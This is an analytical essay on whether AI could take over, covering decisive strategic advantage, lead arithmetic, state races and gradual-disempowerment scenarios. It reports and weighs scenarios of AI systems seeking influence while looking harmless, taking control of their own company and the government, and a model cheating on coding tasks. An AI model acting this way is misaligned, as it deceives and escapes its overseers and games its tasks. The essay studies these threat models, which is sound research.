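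Bostrom's book gives an example in which the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a year. The AI needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become superintelligent. The leader therefore has a superintelligence in month 12, while the follower's AI doesn't do most of the work of improving itself until month 15. A six-month lead would not be unusual, since according to Grace's summary, Bostrom found that leading projects in the past were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest followers.

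A decisive strategic advantage leads to a singleton only if its holder uses it, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to do so than a group of humans. Larks, a reader of Grace's page, imagines a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States would probably have refused it in 1945. An AI that maximised the expected value of its goals would accept if ruling the world was worth more than twice what it already had. Once in charge, it could make its temporary lead permanent by stopping anyone else from catching up.

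Christiano expects AI to spread as other technologies have. He argues that a small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, and that it has a reason to sell what it makes because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. That would be equivalent to $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output. The leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and one spending $50 billion would need a 200-fold increase to reach the same total.

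Another reader, diegocaleiro, thinks even this requirement is too strict, because a project could steal what it needs or concentrate on defeating the world's armies. Christiano replies that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that a government is more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company is to get away with robbing the world. But he agrees with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if the rise took the world by surprise, and the two disagree mainly about how likely such a rise is.

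### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every T months, a developer with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T).

| Doubling time | Advantage from a four-month lead | Lead needed for a 10,000-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 13 years |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4.4 years |
| 1 month | 16 times | 13 months |
| 1 week | about 170,000 times | 3 months |

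A four-month lead can therefore make very little difference or be almost decisive. A doubling time of four months is close to the recent trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but a system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't twice as powerful.

"Capability" here also excludes factories, armies, territory and legal authority. An AI that is sixteen times better at research doesn't give its company an army, and local police can still enter the building that houses its computers. The company could use its lead to acquire some of these things, by earning money or designing weapons, but if building a factory takes two years, a four-month lead may be gone before the factory opens.

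### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, which he took to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a thirty-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world since that revolution. For example, the best wooden battleships of 1850 had little chance against the armoured steamships that navies were building soon after 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company might keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

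He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 25 a month, the lead is four months. If the rival's research becomes four times as fast, the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only one month.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

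If the doubling time falls from four months to one, a four-month lead grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16, but only if the lead is still four months long. If the leader stays just one doubling ahead, its lead shrinks to a month and the factor is still 2. Faster progress therefore enlarges the leader's advantage only if the leader produces much of that progress privately.

Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong, though he didn't rule out its conclusion. He thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had told him that a major country might pull ahead like this but a company would not. Kokotajlo answers that a company could take control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks instead of fighting it, possibly after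 the company's own AI had taken control of the company.

### A few hundred Spaniards

In Kokotajlo's historical cases, small forces defeated much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 with no more than a few thousand men.

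The usual objection is that the Spaniards had help from smallpox, which killed a large part of the Aztec population, and from tens of thousands of local allies who fought beside Cortés. Disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans, but he took ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo replies, in a comment on Grace's page, that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

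The conquests by Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso are a good reply to the claim that a conqueror must begin with more resources than everyone else. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI Impacts post that describes them, warns that its author is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

These cases also fit the single-system reading poorly. The Aztecs had no steel, guns or horses, so the Spaniards' lead was far greater than a few months or years. The gaps between Spain, Portugal and France were small, and none of them conquered all the other empires. AI developers today are in roughly the position of the European powers. If humans are in the position of the Aztecs, the cases support the collective reading better.

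### How long would an attack take?

A small lead could still be decisive if the leader could disable its rivals before they were ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, model this with three lengths of time. The second AI lags behind the first by LT, the first needs AT to prepare and carry out an attack, and the second needs DT to prepare a defence. A single AI wins if

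AT < LT + DT.

If the second AI is 120 days behind and needs 30 days to prepare, the first wins if it can attack within 150 days. The length of takeoff cancels out because it is the same for both AIs. But a fast takeoff might also shorten the time the first AI needs to attack, so this result may not conflict with Bostrom's view.

Their results depend heavily on the inputs. In one of their examples, the lag is months while attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days on average and a defence takes 3, the chance falls to about 0.3%. They think attackers may have the advantage in hacking, at least when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, though a defender with enough resources can find and repair most weaknesses.

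The model defines an attack as something that permanently disempowers anyone who hasn't prepared a defence, so it assumes much of what critics of the takeover premise dispute. The defence also doesn't start from nothing when the second AI arrives, because people already have armies, backups and network security. The model is more useful for showing that the single-system reading depends on an AI being able to disarm all its rivals in roughly the time by which it leads them.

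### How far apart are the developers?

Leads have been short so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025 with 150, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it that November with 154, and OpenAI led again in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The lead changed at least twice in thirteen months. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Gemini 3 Pro's four-point lead over GPT-5 equals three to four months of progress.

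Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly others catch up. Epoch found in October 2025 that they trailed the best model by about three months on average. They were still behind a year later, when Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the index that month.

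These figures cover released models, so they would not include a much better model that a company kept to itself, which is the kind of hoarding Kokotajlo describes. METR's estimates for 2026 are also slight evidence that Anthropic has sped up more than the field as a whole. But nothing published suggests a lead of years, and at recent rates of progress a lead of months amounts to a factor of about two.

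### Could a state get far enough ahead?

A state already has the army and territory that a company lacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. With *subnuclear dominance*, a state could defeat its rivals in most ways, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a *strategic monopoly*, the state could prevent that retaliation too. AI might locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make missile defences good enough to block any remaining missiles. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage.

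Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state expecting a rival to gain an AI monopoly would act to prevent it. The state could corrupt the rival's training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

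But thezvi doubts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that this kind of deterrence would work, because each state would have to believe that superintelligence is close and that its rivals would take great risks to stop it. States have rarely launched preventive strikes, and nobody stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons. He isn't confident that sabotage would cause even a few months' delay, or that such a delay would achieve much. But it might achieve a lot in a close race. With a doubling time of one month, a three-month delay would reduce the leader's advantage from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2. The rivals would have to keep sabotaging the leader, and AI systems that check each other's work may make that harder.

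*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons against it. Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. To provide that advantage, the AI's capability must grow too fast for rivals to keep up, and the AI must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. But if everyone expects this, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. People are also most likely to lose control of the AI when its capability grows very fast. If they kept control, whoever commanded the AI could dominate their own country as easily as its enemies.

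They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If its rival holds back with probability q, restraint has an expected value of 3q and racing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one half. Inspections that raise q could therefore prevent a race. Inspections wouldn't work for a state that valued winning above mutual restraint, as some governments may.

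Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could use AI to dominate the world in the near future. In a LessWrong post, he distinguishes the claim that some possible AI would let a superpower do this from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it failed to impose the governments it wanted. China is much stronger than any of them and has nuclear weapons. A race might therefore end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with both sides more heavily armed than before.

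These wars are weaker evidence than they look, because they were limited. American voters and leaders were willing to spend only so much money and lose only so many lives when their own survival wasn't at stake. A state fighting for its existence would accept far greater losses, and an AI that wanted power might not care about harm to people at all. Mateusz recognises this difference. He measures a state's success by whether it can impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm, and he thinks an AI could be able to take over civilisation even if it couldn't reliably secure victory for one country.

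Nuclear deterrence is a better reason to doubt that a state could dominate the world. Even a country twice as good at everything else could lose its cities to a nuclear attack within hours. To escape that threat, it would have to find or block nearly every warhead. A lead of a few months seems too short to build and test the technology for this, unless AI greatly speeds up work on physical systems.

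### Which reading do small leads threaten?

The single-system reading is hard to defend if leads stay small. An AI twice as capable as its nearest rival but much weaker than all its rivals combined can't count on defeating them. Defenders of this reading would have to show that the gap will widen sharply later, that an attack would be very quick, or that the rival systems would join the leader. Each is possible, and one reader of Grace's page adds that a single winner could still emerge long after the first race is over. But the small gaps between today's systems are evidence against the single-system reading, at least for the near future.

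They aren't evidence against the collective reading, which doesn't require any system to be ahead of the others. If five companies build equally capable systems, those systems could still outmatch humanity by acting together. Close competition may make this happen sooner, because each company has a reason to deploy its systems widely before the others do.

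## Does the argument survive without a decisive strategic advantage?

If no AI system or developer gets far ahead of the rest, no single system can take over in the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. But people could still lose control of their future. Several writers have described how this might happen in a world of many competing AI systems, and in some of their accounts no AI seeks power.

### Four accounts without a single winner

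Bostrom described such a world in the same book that argues for a single winner. *Superintelligence 17*, another part of Grace's reading group, summarises his *multipolar* scenarios, in which no single agent takes over. He supposes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that governments regulate them lightly, and that everyone's property is secure. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than the substitute costs. If a machine does an accountant's work for two dollars an hour, accountants will earn about two dollars an hour, which may not be enough to live on. The owners of capital receive the rest of the income, which is enormous. Bostrom compares workers to horses, which became more useful with ploughs and carriages but were later replaced by tractors and cars.

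People with savings could do very well for a while. But programs can copy themselves very quickly, and if every new mind received resources from a common pool, the number of minds would grow until resources ran short. Bostrom, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, says most humans might become "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Grace thinks this is unlikely. She expects people to do quite well if they own some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and don't have too many children.

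Bostrom's scenario is mainly about poverty, whereas Christiano's is about control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he calls the AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage a stereotype, and says failure will probably look different. His scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a police force can learn by experiment how to reduce *reported* crime, but it might do so by discouraging victims from coming forward. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so companies and governments become extremely good at producing the right figures. At first people notice the problem and choose better measures, but eventually that also becomes too complicated for them and they have to leave it to AI. Investors might still try to use their profits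 to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

He also describes a "bang", in which AI systems collectively take over, whereas the whimper is a loss without a contest. Some AI systems may come to seek influence, and training may not remove these systems, because they can gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They behave well until a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, comes when people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano adds that if AI progressed fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype.

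In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out and no particular person or AI is responsible. Software becomes able to manage companies, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and energy begin to trade mostly with one another, until this "production web" no longer needs human companies. People enjoy cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms are harmful. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

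Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Similarly, competition keeps the economy moving towards automation, whoever is leading.

But competition doesn't fully explain the ending. An automated company that obeyed its shareholders could be as efficient as the others and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. Because shareholders need oxygen, they would have reason to preserve it. In Critch's story, nobody deliberately chose the companies' real objectives, which are opaque results of training. He therefore seems to assume that people have already failed to control their AI systems' goals.

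*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path to catastrophe that requires even less of AI. The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

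One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and mentions how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so fast-spreading damage isn't necessarily permanent. Her scenario also fits the takeover premise poorly, since neither humans nor AI end up in control.

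### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed mechanism. It doesn't require AI systems to seek power or to improve suddenly. In outline:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
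3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
4. Economies, cultures and states then stop depending on people, who also find it harder to steer them.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in the others.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect what happens, and they can't get their influence back.

About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If companies no longer needed that work, much of the economy might eventually serve AI operations instead of people, for example by building data centres.

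People could lose influence over the economy even as they got richer. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while humans' share of spending fell from 100% to 20%. People would be twice as rich but would have far less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

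Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also point to *rentier states*, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to depend less on their citizens.

The tax system shows how quietly this dependence could disappear. Suppose labour's share of income is s, and a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. The fraction of its revenue that comes from wages is

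0.3s / (0.3s + 0.2(1 − s)).

If s is 60%, wages provide 69% of the revenue. If s falls to 10%, they provide 14%, but total revenue falls only from 26% to 21% of national income. Economic growth could easily make up the difference, so the government might never face a crisis that forced it to think about what had changed.

The less familiar cultural argument is that harmful ideas could last much longer if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody persona that Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. People posted the conversations online, they became part of the text that later models learnt from, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

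Kulveit and colleagues think that using one area to protect another would only move the problem from one area to another. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to support the government would then depend on it, which would give the government power over them. The companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax.

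This point matters because a simpler version of the argument is easy to answer. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the main pathway is that AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. A government could prevent that by paying everyone an income, unless the payments created the new kind of dependence.

Norway is an awkward case for this view because it has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a healthy democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, so good institutions may last even when a government depends less on its taxpayers. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if the government hardly needed them.

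### Could people keep control?

One objection is that people will own the AI and so receive its profits. The interviewer Rob Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, in August 2025. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Human owners might similarly become a small group that contributes nothing to an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, and others might stop respecting their property. He admitted having no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep a small share forever.

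That concession is important because a thousandth of an economy a thousand times larger would equal everything the world produces today. The aristocracy is also a mixed precedent, since many of its descendants are still rich. Ownership could therefore protect people from poverty even if it didn't keep them in control.

Votes might protect people who own nothing. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge and then break the promise, because any country that slows automation will fall behind its rivals. He also told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict their freedom to prevent chaos. He may be right, but those people would also be a large group of voters.

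People could also use AI to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue on people's behalf. But they don't think obedient AI is enough, because each system could follow its instructions and the combined result could still be something nobody wanted. In overfishing, for example, each crew does what its owner asks, but together they deplete the fish stocks. However, if everyone had an excellent adviser, people would presumably see the danger, so the argument has to explain why they would still fail to agree on a solution. Countries did agree to protect the ozone layer, but they have done much worse with climate change.

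A further objection is that people could reverse the process if they disliked the results. Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this might not remain possible. If people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, the system as a whole would be much more powerful than humans and could stop them from undoing the change. Counting the AI workers, almost everyone who does anything in the world would oppose undoing it.

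But AI workers that obeyed people wouldn't stop them from taking back control. So the loss of control is permanent only if the AI systems would resist, or if people can't agree to take back control or can't manage without AI. If the AI systems would resist, the argument again depends on AI being able to defeat humanity collectively; otherwise, it depends on a permanent failure of human cooperation. *Gradual disempowerment* can therefore describe two different dangers, and only the one in which AI resists needs the takeover premise in its usual form.

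In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition, because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. He prefers the metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The belief that AI is about to transform society could also cause a political upheaval before any such transformation happens, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

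He is right that predictions of this kind can change what happens, but Kulveit and colleagues say more about resistance than he suggests. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They don't show that this would always work. But opposition wouldn't necessarily make people safer, because a struggle over AI could end in war or repression.

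### Is this a retreat?

Gradual accounts appeared before it became clear that AI companies were staying close together, so the dates don't support the suspicion that proponents adopted them in response. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Bostrom was already writing in 2002 about a slow erosion of human values as an existential risk. In 2008, Hanson was defending a future with many competing projects. Christiano and Critch published their accounts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Only Kasirzadeh's paper, from January 2024, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, from January 2025, came later.

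Most of these writers didn't abandon the single-system reading either. Christiano had already doubted it, and Bostrom discussed both possibilities in one book. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument for a decisive lead but didn't rule one out. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned, now worries about gradual disempowerment too. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, it gets some way before people fail to align AI or a much faster takeover happens. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't change their position, and in their book, published the same year as *Gradual Disempowerment*, one AI still defeats everyone.

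So the gradual accounts were not invented to rescue the single-system reading. But someone who gives up that reading today can easily adopt a gradual account instead, and we can ask whether the switch adds any content.

### Falling wages and other predictions

Whether the switch is progressive in Lakatos's sense depends on what the gradual version predicts. The single-system version predicts little about the economy before a takeover, because an AI could plot in secret while life went on as usual. The gradual version predicts that labour's share of income will fall, that governments will raise less of their revenue from workers, and that they will then become less responsive to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, how much popular content it produces, and how complicated laws become.

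Many people make the same prediction about labour's share without expecting a catastrophe, so it gives the argument little support by Lakatos's standard. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 2018 about technology that replaces workers. The prediction that governments will neglect citizens they don't need is more distinctive. Rentier states fit it, but Kulveit and colleagues used those states to develop the argument, so by Zahar's test the states don't count as new support. A better test would be a rich democracy that came to rely mainly on taxes from AI companies, but none exists yet.

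Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete. Relative disempowerment could also look like an economic boom. Both ideas are reasonable, but they mean that high wages and strong growth wouldn't refute the argument until very late. Critch is more specific about timing. According to Kulveit and colleagues, he gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and he places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

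The labour market of 2026 supports neither side strongly. American unemployment was still low in the spring. In August, however, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap might be an early stage of displacement, since companies can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. It might also be an adjustment like those other technologies have caused, after which workers moved into new jobs.

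Small changes in labour's share of income would be hard to interpret too. By most official measures the American share has drifted down since about 2000, long before language models could have affected it, although Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century. A further fall of a point or two would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect, but a fall from 60% to 40% would be hard to explain without AI.

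The gradual version makes more predictions than the single-system version about the years before a catastrophe, so it is theoretically progressive. It isn't yet empirically progressive because none of its distinctive predictions has come true.

### Less from AI, more from institutions

The gradual accounts still require substantial capabilities, though they don't require AI to outwit everybody. Carlsmith's argument needs AI that is better than the best humans at *some* important tasks, while Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs AI that can compete with ordinary people at *nearly all* of them, including policing and physical work. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, doubts that this will happen. He predicts that machines will always make some human work more valuable. A doctor, for example, might become more of a motivational coach and friend. Grace replies that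 if a machine could do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run.

The accounts also make claims about institutions that the single-system version can mostly do without.

| Version | What AI has to do | What has to go wrong with institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Single winner | Defeat everyone else, including other AI systems | Very little, because the AI could overcome them |
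| Christiano's whimper | Pursue measurable goals much better than people can pursue what they really want | People can no longer correct the measures |
| Critch | Run companies and factories without people | Regulators fall behind and nobody can shut the companies down |
| Kasirzadeh | Make manipulation, hacking, surveillance and job losses much worse | Several systems fail together and never recover |
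| Kulveit and colleagues | Replace people in almost every role | Ownership, votes and international agreements all fail to protect people |

Each extra claim can lower the probability that all of them are true. Suppose gradual disempowerment requires that AI replaces most workers, that ownership doesn't protect people, that votes don't either, that countries fail to agree on limits, and that the loss is permanent. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why it matters whether failures in one area cause failures in the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do, in which case the later probabilities could be close to 100% once the first few failures have happened.

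Better AI makes the claim about replacing workers more plausible, but it is little evidence for the claims that follow. To support those claims, defenders of the gradual version need evidence about how governments treat people they don't need. That evidence is hard to find because every government so far has needed many people.

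## What observations would count against the two premises?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. They admit that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they call a theory about how AI will turn out functionally unfalsifiable if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, and critics say their work endangers the world, so they aren't neutral, but their complaint could still be right.

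### How much of the charge is about capability?

Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's view that current training methods will give AI strange preferences that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares support this view with six kinds of case, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people cheat and admire Hitler too, so the cases fit human-like drives better than alien ones. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers could make them behave, yet claimed afterwards that their theory was compatible with both.

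Someone could accept all of this and still hold both capability premises. Barnett and colleagues come close to doing so. They write that if genetic engineers kept making people more intelligent for many generations, the enhanced people could eventually defeat everyone else easily. This is nearly the takeover premise, with enhanced humans in place of AI. They give no experimental evidence for it, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could test it.

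The charge does apply to one claim about capability. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test safety measures only in the first period, so the measures must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend some time in a similar middle position, where people can notice and correct problems.

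The example of Microsoft is evidence against a sudden jump in power, but it doesn't show that AI will never be able to overpower humanity. If the takeover premise is true and AI keeps improving, it will eventually gain that ability, even if it improves gradually.

The takeover premise is much easier to test if AI becomes powerful gradually. If AI spends years between harmless and unstoppable, there will be many partial contests between AI and people, and the results will tend to support or undermine the premise. A sudden jump would leave hardly any such contests. A defender who insists on the jump therefore protects her view from contrary evidence, but she also gives up most of the evidence that could have supported it.

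Yudkowsky and Soares say that slow progress wouldn't help, and compare AI to captive dragons that will roast their owners once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how to raise dragons safely, because there are none. They prefer the evidence from language models, which became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and fixed problems. This is evidence that repeated correction works on AI that can't overpower humanity. The two sides disagree about whether it would still work on AI that could.

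### Replies to the charge

The most detailed reply is S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, which reproduces the essay and comments on it point by point. S.K. argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If so, the absence of attempts is little evidence of what stronger models would do. The point is sensible, but accepting it means partly conceding the charge of unfalsifiability. If good behaviour by weak AI never counts as evidence, the evidence that does count may arrive too late to use.

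On gradual progress, S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI step by step and still loses control. An intermediate version has bad goals, but researchers don't notice because they can't read its reasoning. Although a fictional scenario can't show that this is likely, it does show that gradual progress gives people a chance to correct mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will notice them.

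S.K. also says the argument can be rejected only if ultrapowerful beings are impossible in theory, people can easily make them safe by testing weaker ones, or safety carries over easily from one system to the next. This list omits the possibility that the takeover premise is false. A superintelligence might be possible and badly behaved but still unable to beat a world that was ready for it. S.K. seems to recognise this elsewhere, at least for humans, by saying that a superintelligent person couldn't kill everyone and rebuild civilisation alone. Such people would have to work together, as S.K. expects AI systems to do.

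When somebody reposted the essay on the EA Forum, one reader objected to the demand for data, arguing that if a future technology logically implies certain risks, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence for them. But a logical argument is only as credible as its premises, and "a superintelligence could overpower humanity" isn't a truth of logic. Another reader, commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay, compared AI to early humans and suggested that power might have a tipping point, past which people would suddenly be unable to fight back.

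A theory that can predict an outcome can usually predict something about the stages before it, even if not the details. Yudkowsky and Soares could also argue from their example of an ice cube, whose melting is easier to predict than the path of any molecule. But anyone who understands why ice melts can also predict that the cube will be smaller in five minutes.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another EA Forum post, takes a position between the two sides. It agrees that the pessimists' view is hard to test. If today's models behave well, a pessimist can say that later ones will be different, or that today's are only pretending. It adds that the pessimists might still be right. Even so, a claim that nobody can check is a poor basis for great confidence.

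### Who has to prove what?

The same writer thinks much of the disagreement comes from people's different starting points. Sceptics expect pessimists to prove that AI is an exception to the record of earlier technologies, which people made safe by trial and error. Pessimists start from the idea that anything more powerful than humanity is dangerous, so they expect sceptics to prove otherwise.

The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had examined the same habit in 2017, in a blog post about the feasibility premise. He set out two rival hypotheses:

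- **H1**: Superintelligence is hard. Human technology won't bring it within reach by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2**: Superintelligence is relatively easy. Human technology will bring it within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, accepted that superintelligence was possible in principle but treated H1 as true until somebody refuted it. Häggström compares this to Popper's favourite example, the claim that all swans are white, which stands until somebody finds a swan of another colour. By the same reasoning, H1 would stand until somebody built a superintelligence. He says his colleagues dismissed all other evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility".

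Häggström responds by imagining someone with the opposite attitude. This person dislikes H1 and says that if H2 is false, there must be some definite obstacle, perhaps a mathematical proof that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until someone identifies such an obstacle, this person will consider H2 overwhelmingly more plausible. Häggström thinks the two attitudes are equally arbitrary and that neither hypothesis should be accepted by default.

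He is right about this, but treating the hypotheses symmetrically means that both sides must give reasons, not that each hypothesis gets a probability of 50%. Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the worry that a particle collider at CERN would create a black hole that destroyed the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the black hole was very unlikely, and that nobody had done the same for AI. The lack of such a paper is a reason not to assume that the risk from AI is tiny, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

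### What a deadline changes

One black swan proves that non-white swans exist, but no number of white swans proves that they don't. The claim that superintelligence is attainable at some date has the same form. Building a superintelligence would prove it, but a century of failure wouldn't disprove it, because someone could still succeed in the next century.

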